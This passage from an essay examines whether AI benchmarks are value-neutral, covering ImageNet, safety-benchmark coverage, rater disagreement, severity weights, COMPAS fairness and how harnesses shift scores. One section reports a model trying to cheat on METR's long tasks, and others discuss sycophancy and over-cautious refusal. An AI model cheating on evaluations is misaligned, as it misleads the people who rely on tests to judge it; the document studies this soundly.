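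The least ambitious conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind. Suppose a model f gives the answer f(xᵢ) to each of n items, the key gives the answer yᵢ, and a rule ℓ turns any difference between the two into an error. The measured error is the average over the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers want to know a model's expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error they would get on an endless supply of items from the same source. They can estimate it from the average error on a test set if nobody used the test items to build the model, the items are independent random draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them.

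None of these conditions refers to anyone's values, which supports the case for neutrality. But both formulas include the answer key. If the key is one-sided, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of how far the model agrees with that key.

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Dotan and Milli connect its yearly contest, in which models sorted pictures into 1,000 classes, with the rise of deep learning. Between 2010 and 2015 the reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and researchers took this as a measure of progress in image classification generally. That conclusion depends on three steps, each with its own assumptions.

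The first step goes from the contest's pictures to new pictures gathered in the same way. The main worry is that researchers had spent years adjusting their models based on their results on the same test pictures. Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by making a new test set using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. But the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, and it should not have shrunk if years of adjustment had caused it, so Recht and colleagues attributed the gap to small differences in how they had collected the pictures.

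The second step is to generalize from ImageNet to other tests of image classification. Even slight changes to the pictures can raise error rates substantially, so a model's error rate on ImageNet may not hold on another test, but the ranking of the models mostly stays the same.

The third step goes from a collection of tests to the task itself, and experiments help less here. Somebody has to argue that these classes, these pictures and this way of scoring amount to image classification. The organisers picked most of the classes at random from more than 5,000 in the full database, which follows an English word list called WordNet. They added 90 dog breeds to make the contest harder, so at least 9% of the classes were dogs. Each picture had one correct label, although Shankar and colleagues later estimated that about a fifth could reasonably have several.

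The contest made up for this by allowing five guesses, which led to some odd results. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores don't show how often a model will make mistakes on images in general. The scores do support the weaker claim that models that rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher on other image tests too.

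Both sides of the argument about neutrality can use this analysis. A defender can put every disputed judgement into the assumptions, A, and publish them. Whether the scores and A together imply the conclusion is then a question of logic and evidence, and a reader who objects to the dogs can reject A and keep the measurements. A critic can answer that people who quote a score seldom quote A with it. For a word like "safe", A must also include a claim such as "these are the harms that matter", which data cannot establish. The defender's method is sound, but it makes the value judgement visible to readers rather than removing it.

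### The comparison with intelligence tests

Words like "safe" are hard to define in purely technical terms because they express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. For example, when we call someone open-minded, we describe how they tend to treat new evidence and also praise them for it. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that "intelligence" is also a thick concept, whether applied to humans or machines. They conclude that makers of AI benchmarks face the same value-laden choices as makers of IQ tests, and can learn from the disputes over those tests.

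Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by replacing the thick concept with a technical one. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a statistical factor, *g*, to represent what these performances have in common. Warne and Burningham suggest that researchers study *g*, whose boundaries are determined by statistical observation, instead of "intelligence", which cultures define differently.

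Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this helps only with the most general ability and doesn't settle how to define narrower ones, such as working memory. Psychologists also worry that *g* may vary with the set of tests they use to calculate it. Researchers defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict education, occupation and health, and they look for these outcomes because people care about them.

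Benchmarks for language models raise similar questions. SuperGLUE's makers meant it to measure progress towards general language understanding by averaging scores on eight tasks. Raji and colleagues complained that the makers seemed to have chosen the tasks more for convenience than on the basis of any theory of what understanding a language involves. The makers of HELM, a later benchmark, included toxic language detection, said openly that their selection reflected social priorities, and listed what it left out.

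Testers who can't check every outcome a benchmark score might predict must also choose which ones to check. For a language benchmark, they might check whether the score predicts how well a model serves speakers of American English, or how well it serves everyone else.

The comparison holds best for the choice of tasks and for the effects of testing. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils may do better later partly because of the resources, which would make the test look more predictive than it is. The effect may be even stronger for AI, because developers keep the models that score well and discard the rest.

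The comparison between IQ tests and AI benchmarks is weaker in other respects. The case for *g* rests on a pattern found in people, and abilities may not go together in the same way in a language model. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that researchers shouldn't simply give human tests to language models, partly because it is unclear whether the two sorts of "cognition" are comparable. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves note that IQ researchers want to know how far heredity and environment cause differences in scores, a question with no counterpart in AI benchmarking. People have long used attempts to explain those differences to justify social hierarchies, so that history doesn't apply directly to AI benchmarks. A low IQ score can also harm the person who took the test, while a bad benchmark harms people less directly, for example when a toxicity test applies one culture's standard to everyone.

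Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also argue that every benchmark is partly evaluative, because ranking one model above another expresses approval. But ranking does not seem to require approval. Someone with no interest in running can rank runners by their times. Ranking models on MNIST, an old benchmark in which models identify handwritten digits, is more like that than like judging someone's character. The argument is much stronger for benchmarks that rate models as "safe", "toxic" or "fair".

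A tester could treat "safe" as Warne and Burningham treat "intelligence", and report only that a chatbot refused 380 of 400 listed requests. That report describes the chatbot without evaluating it. But a hospital would care about the figure only if it believed that a chatbot ought to refuse those requests, and anyone who reads the figure as a measure of safety is making a value judgement.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that once researchers have chosen the tasks and the standards of validity, they should evaluate the research by epistemic values alone. A careful supporter of the value-free ideal could accept this, and would disagree mainly about how much of the result those choices had already determined.

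### Which risks the benchmarks cover

The teenage benchmark accompanies Yu and colleagues' review of 210 AI safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid that risk managers use to classify risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that people already know and have defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
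| New forms of risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 | 16% |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | 2% |
| Behaviour that nobody anticipated | 2 | 1% |

A typical benchmark in the largest group tests a model on a fixed list of prompts that have caused earlier models to break their rules. The second group includes programs that keep altering such prompts to find new ones that work. The third includes tests of how a model behaves when given data unlike its training data. One of the two benchmarks in the last group puts several models together to see how they affect each other.

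The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks use only exchanges of one message and one reply, so they can't measure harm that builds up over a conversation. Only 34% specify which risks they leave out.

These figures are rough, and Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. They searched major conferences and a preprint library, adding benchmarks until new ones showed no new patterns. This is a good way to find kinds of problem, but it doesn't give a random sample.

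The 81% is also less damning than it sounds, because a fixed test can hardly look for a failure that nobody has thought of. A building inspector who checks for known fire hazards is doing a useful job, but it is a mistake to take a pass to mean that there are no hazards. The 34% therefore seems the more serious finding, since every test has to leave something out but its makers can always say what they left out.

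Testers who take their list of risks from an outside authority are still choosing what to test. The AIR 2024 benchmark took its categories from regulatory sources. In a comparison by its developers, the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of AIR 2024's detailed categories, and the notable gaps included discrimination against protected groups. Using regulatory sources improved coverage and makes the testers' decisions easier to defend, but it leaves out any risk that regulators haven't yet written down.

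Categories can also hide differences between their items. Ghosh and colleagues found that prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into different clusters, such as planning an operation and playing a role in a story. Two chatbots could get the same score under that label even if one refused only the role-play prompts and the other refused only the planning prompts.

Criticism of benchmarks now comes from many fields. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorts their criticisms into nine groups. The reviewers had a practical reason to do this, since they work for the European Commission's research centre and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks.

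One literature review reports that published work supports the view that no benchmark is neutral. But the reviewers started from one well-known critical article, followed its references and citations, and kept only papers mainly about the failings of benchmarks. A collection chosen this way will support the view that benchmarks have failings. It is good evidence of how many different objections exist, but it doesn't provide any evidence of how often they apply to a typical benchmark.

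Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a finding by Koch and colleagues that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from some other domain. In those cases, the people who drew conclusions from the test items had not chosen them for that purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such users can't control many of the assumptions their conclusions need.

Safety is a fairly recent concern in AI evaluation. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, identified 67 values that highly cited machine-learning papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 presented as merits of their own work. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency. Birhane disputes that these are purely technical merits. The papers predate today's chatbots, and what researchers praise in their papers isn't the same as what a benchmark measures.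 Still, the ranking helps to explain why researchers already had well-developed tests of accuracy when they began to need tests of harm.

### Whose answers go into the key

Once testers have chosen their items, someone has to supply the right answers. ImageNet's organisers used workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. At least ten workers labelled each picture, and the organisers dropped the labels on which the workers disagreed. This removes careless mistakes, but it also favours pictures that are easy to agree about, so the test has a smaller share of doubtful cases than the world does.

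Who decides the right answer probably matters little when the question is whether a picture shows a schnauzer, but it matters more when the question is whether a chatbot's reply is offensive. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Ali and colleagues in which people of different backgrounds rated replies to identical scenarios. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in them than liberal participants did, and Black participants saw more than White participants did. A tester who recruited mostly men would therefore rate the same chatbot as less toxic than one who recruited mostly women.

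Most testers need a single answer for each item, and they often get it by majority vote. Suppose ten people rate each of 100 replies, and three of the ten belong to a group that the replies insult. If those three rate every reply harmful and the other seven rate none harmful, no reply counts as harmful by majority vote. Averaging the same ratings gives 30% harmful, and reporting them separately by group gives 100% for the insulted group and 0% for the others.

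Majority voting suits only some kinds of disagreement. If one worker in ten clicks the wrong button, the vote corrects the error. If a picture shows a dog in a street, "dog" and "street" are both right, but the vote keeps only one. If groups differ over what counts as an insult, the winning label depends on how many people from each group the tester hired.

Yu and colleagues say that systematic disagreement of this last kind is "signal, not noise", and they want testers to preserve it where appropriate. That is good advice, but it doesn't mean that every group is equally right. The three people who object may understand something that the other seven have missed, or they may have misread the replies, and testers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Even a tester who reports each group's ratings separately must decide how to divide people into groups, and a company that releases one chatbot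 for everyone still has to choose whose objections to act on.

Increasingly, the rater is another language model, which is cheap and doesn't get tired. In the teenage benchmark, the model's ratings exactly matched an expert's on 23 of 30 items (77%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 60% and 88%. The pattern of the mismatches is more worrying than their number, because most arose where the expert had inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. Such a test is largely meant to show whether a chatbot understands what a teenager is hinting at, so the model was weakest at judging a skill central to the test.

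An evaluation that uses a model judge still depends on human raters. The judge's standards come from its training and the testers' instructions, and testers usually check it by comparing its judgements with people's, as Wu and colleagues did with their grader. Even a perfect match would show only that the judge's standards are the same as those of the people in the comparison.

### The same advice, judged for different people

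Raters also need to know something about the person who will act on an answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. They based their questions on Reddit posts, kept only questions that anyone might ask, and put these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

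They then asked professionals from the two fields to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client has several problems at once, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. A language model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the profile of an invented client. The chatbots hadn't seen the profiles, so the answers were identical and only the information given to o3 changed.

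| Rating made with | Typical safety score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the user | 5 (safe) |
| A low-vulnerability profile | 5 to 6 |
| A medium-vulnerability profile | about 5 for finance, 4 for health |
| A high-vulnerability profile | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three chatbots and in both fields. Real users may say something about themselves when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which they added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. In one version they chose the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and in the other the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap.

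The exact numbers deserve little weight because the judge was a model, and the team did not formally validate its ratings against human ones. The model might also mark an answer down because a profile full of misfortunes sounds alarming, not because it has found a way the advice would hurt that client. Ratings by doctors and financial advisers would help separate these possibilities, but the team judged them too hard to obtain for an exploratory study. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the mechanism is familiar from the potassium-rich diet that one of Draelos and colleagues' physicians objected to.

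Much of this difference is factual. Whether a diet will harm a particular patient depends on the patient's kidneys, and two physicians with opposite politics can agree about it. The tester makes a value judgement when deciding whose risk the score should represent. Rating advice without a user profile means assuming something like an average user, and the score can look good even when the advice endangers a minority. Rating it for the most vulnerable user protects that minority, but advice that serves most people well would also fail, and a developer who trained a chatbot to pass might make it uselessly cautious for everyone else. Reporting the scores separately, as Kempermann and colleagues do, at least lets readers make that judgement themselves.

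### Answers that no rater can change

Defenders of neutrality can fairly object that the examples so far favour the critics, since nobody expects people to agree about offensiveness. Many benchmarks instead have items such as mathematical proofs, which are either correct or contain an error, and programs, which either return the right output or don't. If most raters rejected a valid proof, they would be wrong. Yu and colleagues accept part of this contrast. They describe abilities such as olympiad mathematics and coding as "contested but bounded", whereas what counts as safe depends heavily on context and institutions.

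Some safety tests also have items with factual answers, such as whether a chatbot gave away a password it was instructed to protect. The only value judgement in these items is the decision to include them.

Much still depends on what the tester chooses to check. A program "works" if it passes the checks somebody wrote, but those may cover the output while ignoring speed, security and whether a colleague could understand the code. A flawless proof may solve a problem that the tester picked because it was easy to mark. As in the ImageNet case, someone must also argue that solving these problems shows mathematical ability, or that passing these checks shows that a system is a good programmer.

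Testers also have a reason to prefer questions with undisputed answers, which are easier to mark and defend. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the complaint that benchmarks oversimplify the world by concentrating on what is easy to quantify. A medical test that asked only for facts, such as the maximum dose of a drug, could avoid nearly all disputes over its answer key. But it would miss the requests for advice that Draelos and colleagues focused on, which need physicians to judge the answers.

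## Turning behaviour into a score

Once raters have marked every answer, testers need a rule for turning the marks into a number. Some choices in that rule are moral, such as how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one. Others are technical, such as which software to run the model in, and people can often settle them by asking what the score is for. Some scores are also wrong because a program misread the answers or somebody entered a figure in the wrong row. Any of these choices or errors can change which system scores highest, but a software bug isn't evidence that a test reflects moral values.

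### Weighing minor and severe failures

Suppose a tester gives two chatbots 1,000 requests where a failure would do minor harm and 1,000 where it would do severe harm. Chatbot A fails on 10% of the minor-harm requests and 1% of the severe-harm ones, while chatbot B fails on 4% and 2%. If every failure counts the same, A's failure rate is 5.5% and B's is 3%, so B looks safer. If a severe failure counts ten times as much as a minor one, A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.24, so A looks safer.

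The two chatbots tie when a severe failure counts six times as much as a minor one. That figure comes from the test results, but more testing of the chatbots couldn't show whether the right weight is above or below six. People who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on which chatbot is better. Someone who prefers a weight of 10 and someone who prefers 24, the weight Wu and colleagues gave to severe medical errors, would both choose A.

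Few makers of safety benchmarks address the question. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. A pass-or-fail rate also weights failures, by treating them all as equally bad. The rate depends on the mix of items too. If the tester above had used 1,900 minor items and 100 severe ones, severe failures would have had almost no effect on it.

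Grading failures doesn't determine their weights either, because grades only rank them. For their benchmark about distressed teenagers, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert a clinical scale, which rates the need for action from 0 to 3, into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A failure rated 3 therefore counts as much as ten rated 1, whereas it would have counted as much as three if they had used the ratings themselves as weights.

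### Allowing for how often a failure would happen

A test with equal numbers of items about self-harm and sexual content gives them equal weight, although users may ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues propose correcting for this by multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that concern the subject:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

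They took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, the formula gives these results:

| Subject | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 requests |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
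| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

A shorter table in the same paper swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, which makes violence appear to be the largest exposure. Multiplying the figures reveals the mistake, and the paper's longer table gives the correct values for both.

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the estimated exposure to sexual content is about a thousand times the exposure to self-harm. Sexual content is therefore the model's bigger problem unless a failure over self-harm is more than about a thousand times as bad, which is a moral judgement. The estimates are also uncertain, since WildChat's users may not be typical and their requests may be milder than the benchmark's prompts.

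Multiplying by the number of users changes what the score measures. On scenarios involving suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found the same rate of inadequate replies, 12.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They then estimated potential harm by also accounting for how many teenagers use each company's product, how severe the scenarios were, and how far the replies fell short. GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times Claude's, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest rate of inadequate replies, 9.7%, but about seven times Claude's potential harm. These estimates, though rough, might help a health authority decide which company to approach first, but the rates would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child.

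Yu and colleagues also tried expressing harm in money. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in response to about 0.6% of prompts that used known tricks to elicit it. They multiplied this rate by rough estimates of how often people use such tricks, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit and how much courts award, and got a cost of around $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They offer this only as an illustration. The figure measures the company's expected loss, so it leaves out the harm to writers whose work the model copied but who couldn't afford to sue.

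### COMPAS and the fairness theorem

As well as disagreeing about weights, people can disagree about whether predictions are fair, even when they accept the same counts of right and wrong predictions. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black defendants.

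Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with the same ratings.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both sides could be right about the numbers. Her argument uses four quantities, which anyone can calculate for each group separately. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to flag, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. These are always related as follows:

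FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people reoffend, and the software flags 60% of them, or 300 people. Because the PPV is 0.6, these 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of whom do not reoffend. The group has 500 non-reoffenders, so the false-positive rate is 40%.

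In the other group, 300 people reoffend, and the software flags 180 of them. At the same PPV, it flags 300 people in total, 120 of whom do not reoffend. This group has 700 non-reoffenders, so its false-positive rate is about 17%. A non-reoffender in the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the software has the same PPV and misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

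The same thing happened in Broward County. By ProPublica's count, about 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Combined with the other reported figures, those base rates give false-positive rates of about 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding.

The theorem shows that if two groups have different base rates, a predictor cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both unless it never flags anyone wrongly. More data or a better program may reduce the number of errors, but the conflict remains as long as some people are wrongly flagged. The proof is arithmetic and does not depend on anyone's values. The theorem also applies to other yes-or-no classifiers, such as a filter that blocks abusive messages.

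The theorem doesn't determine which of the three to give up. The case for equal false-positive rates is that people who will not reoffend should run the same risk of wrongful detention whatever their race. The case for equal predictive value is that a judge should be able to read a rating the same way for everyone. Courts could equalise the false-positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but they would then treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of race. Some statisticians add that false-positive rates depend on how many people in a group fall near the cut-off, so unequal rates don't by themselves show that the software treats people with the same risk differently.

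Some of the dispute was technical. ProPublica counted medium scores as well as high ones as predictions of reoffending, and a higher cut-off would have changed every rate. ProPublica also made an error, which Matias Barenstein reported in 2019. It applied its two-year limit only to people who did not reoffend, so its data contained too many reoffenders. This made the base rates and predictive values too high but didn't affect the false-positive and false-negative rates on which ProPublica had based its charge of bias.

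Another problem is that the base rates come from records of arrests and charges, which are not the same as crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference between the groups reflects policing rather than conduct. Whether the police do this is a factual question, but it is hard to answer from the same records.

### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

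A score also needs a rule for responses that the answer key doesn't cover. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR finds it by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length, so the results on a few long tasks can change it a great deal.

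GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some of the tasks, and METR (2026) reported what happened under three ways of counting those attempts:

| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

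An employer who wants the work done has good reason to count cheating as failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success makes more sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can get past people's checks. Working hours are a poor measure of that, since a shortcut may have nothing to do with the length of the task. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating, a common way to treat spoiled data, here removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

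The choice is mostly technical, because it depends on which ability the number is supposed to describe. Acting on the number requires a moral judgement about whether it would be worse to overrate a dangerous model or to underrate it. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and also considered other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems right, since the highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks.

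A chatbot's score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad et al., 2026) excludes them from ChatGPT's accuracy and reports them separately. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 questions right and 10 wrong, and refuses 20. Its score is 70% if refusals count as failures, 87.5% if the tester leaves them out, and 90% if they count as safe answers. A refusal to help build a weapon and a refusal to explain a prescription probably deserve different treatment, and deciding which refusals are good is a moral choice.

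### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and time limits. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games that they have to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

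The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

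OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing mathematical problems. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense the conversation.

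OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its objection is reasonable. A test that discards a model's reasoning between moves partly measures how well the model performs without it. But if each company's model runs in a different harness, it is harder to tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the harness. The choice between the harnesses is technical, and it depends on whether the reader wants to compare models under the same conditions or to know the best that one of them can do. It has commercial consequences, but it doesn't require anyone to judge how bad a harm is.

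TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. This was a mistake, because the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra was still far ahead of the older model, but anyone who took the two published figures as results from the same test would have greatly overestimated the gap.

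### Harnesses and safety scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, so its results don't show whether harnesses have a similar effect on safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with the February 2026 versions of six models. It used four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, whether models refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users to please them. Each model answered the questions directly and in three harnesses, or "scaffolds", and the study analysed 60,112 answers.

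| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 75.9% | – |
| The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| A second copy of the model criticises the answer | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| The model splits up the question, answers the parts separately and combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 |

(Gringras calculated the changes before rounding.) These results give defenders of neutrality some support, because two of the three harnesses made almost no difference on average. But Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than two points as negligible, which is itself a judgement about how much error is tolerable. If the questions were typical of real use, a drop of 0.8 points would mean about 8,000 more unsafe answers in every million.

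The larger drop seems to have a partly technical cause. When a model split up a multiple-choice question, the lettered options usually got lost, so it answered each part without them. In a follow-up with 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop for four models and none for Meta's Llama 4. The model may therefore have been no more willing to give a biased answer than before. But anyone who ran these tests on a product with this harness would get the lower score, and a product that splits up users' questions might lose important details in the same way.

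Gringras then gave five of the models 220 questions, both with and without answer options. Safety scores were higher without options, by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy. The ranking also changed. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice format, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus did best in the open format, with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. People rarely give a chatbot lettered options, which is a reason to prefer the open format. However, a language model had to grade the open answers, while a simple program could read the letters, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

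Averages can also hide large changes in individual models. Splitting up the questions changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that used Opus in such a harness and relied on the average would wrongly conclude that the harness had little effect on Opus's sycophancy score.

Some questions in the bias benchmark describe two people without saying which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other questions do contain the answer. Adding the critic harness raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on the first kind but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the second. Whether to accept this trade-off is a moral choice. Someone who mainly wants to prevent unfounded accusations might accept it, but someone who needs to know what a document says would not. A benchmark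 with only the first kind of question would have shown the improvement and missed the decline.

Gringras also had to decide how to score answers that his software couldn't read. If he counted them as unsafe, stepwise reasoning lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points, but if he left them out, it raised the score by 0.6. An unreadable answer is a real fault in a product, but it hardly shows that a model is biased.

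Other differences were scoring mistakes. A faulty text-matching rule created a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual knowledge, and Gringras found the error by reading the answers next to their scores. He also calculated that detecting refusals by keyword, a cheaper method, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Disagreements about values don't explain these errors, and the remedy is to check the scoring.

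He acknowledges that he built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and asks others to repeat the work with a different model. When he left Opus out, the large drop shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6.

Finished products differ from bare models in more than their harness. Encarnación and colleagues asked 401 questions about bias and safety through the ChatGPT website and the developer interface, three times each, with and without web search. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between the website and the developer interface. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and repeating a question produced different answers in up to 21% of cases. Testers who ask each question once, through the developer interface and without search, would miss most of this variation.

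### Ranking models and ranking products

When a model is tested in a harness, its score may be a poor measure of the model alone. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured this for *agents*, systems in which a model uses software and other tools to complete a task in several steps. They examined 22 benchmarks, nine in detail, to find out how reliable the rankings were. Reliability here is the share, from 0 to 1, of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked rather than from the circumstances of the test.

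Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. Results that firmly support a conclusion about which system is better can therefore be very weak evidence about which model is better.

Their formula for ranking models shows why longer tests don't solve this:

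reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variation that comes from lasting differences between models. T is the variation that comes from some models doing better on particular tasks, H is the variation that comes from some doing better in particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variation. The test has t tasks and h harnesses. As the number of tasks grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but H/h stays the same. If M and H are equal and the test uses two harnesses, its reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks it has.

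In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many models ran in just one. Agreement on Online-Mind2Web could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577.

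Whether to count the harness as part of what is being measured or as a disturbance depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer, and the choice doesn't require a moral judgement. A hospital buying a finished product should count the harness as part of the product, and should ask for a new test if the supplier changes the harness. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do in anyone's hands needs results from several harnesses.

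Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. But the nine include airline customer service, scientific programming and competitive programming, and a general ranking has to give each some weight. A company that wants an agent to rebook passengers could reasonably give nearly all the weight to the airline benchmark and accept a less reliable ranking of the ability it needs.

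## Deciding how much evidence of safety is enough

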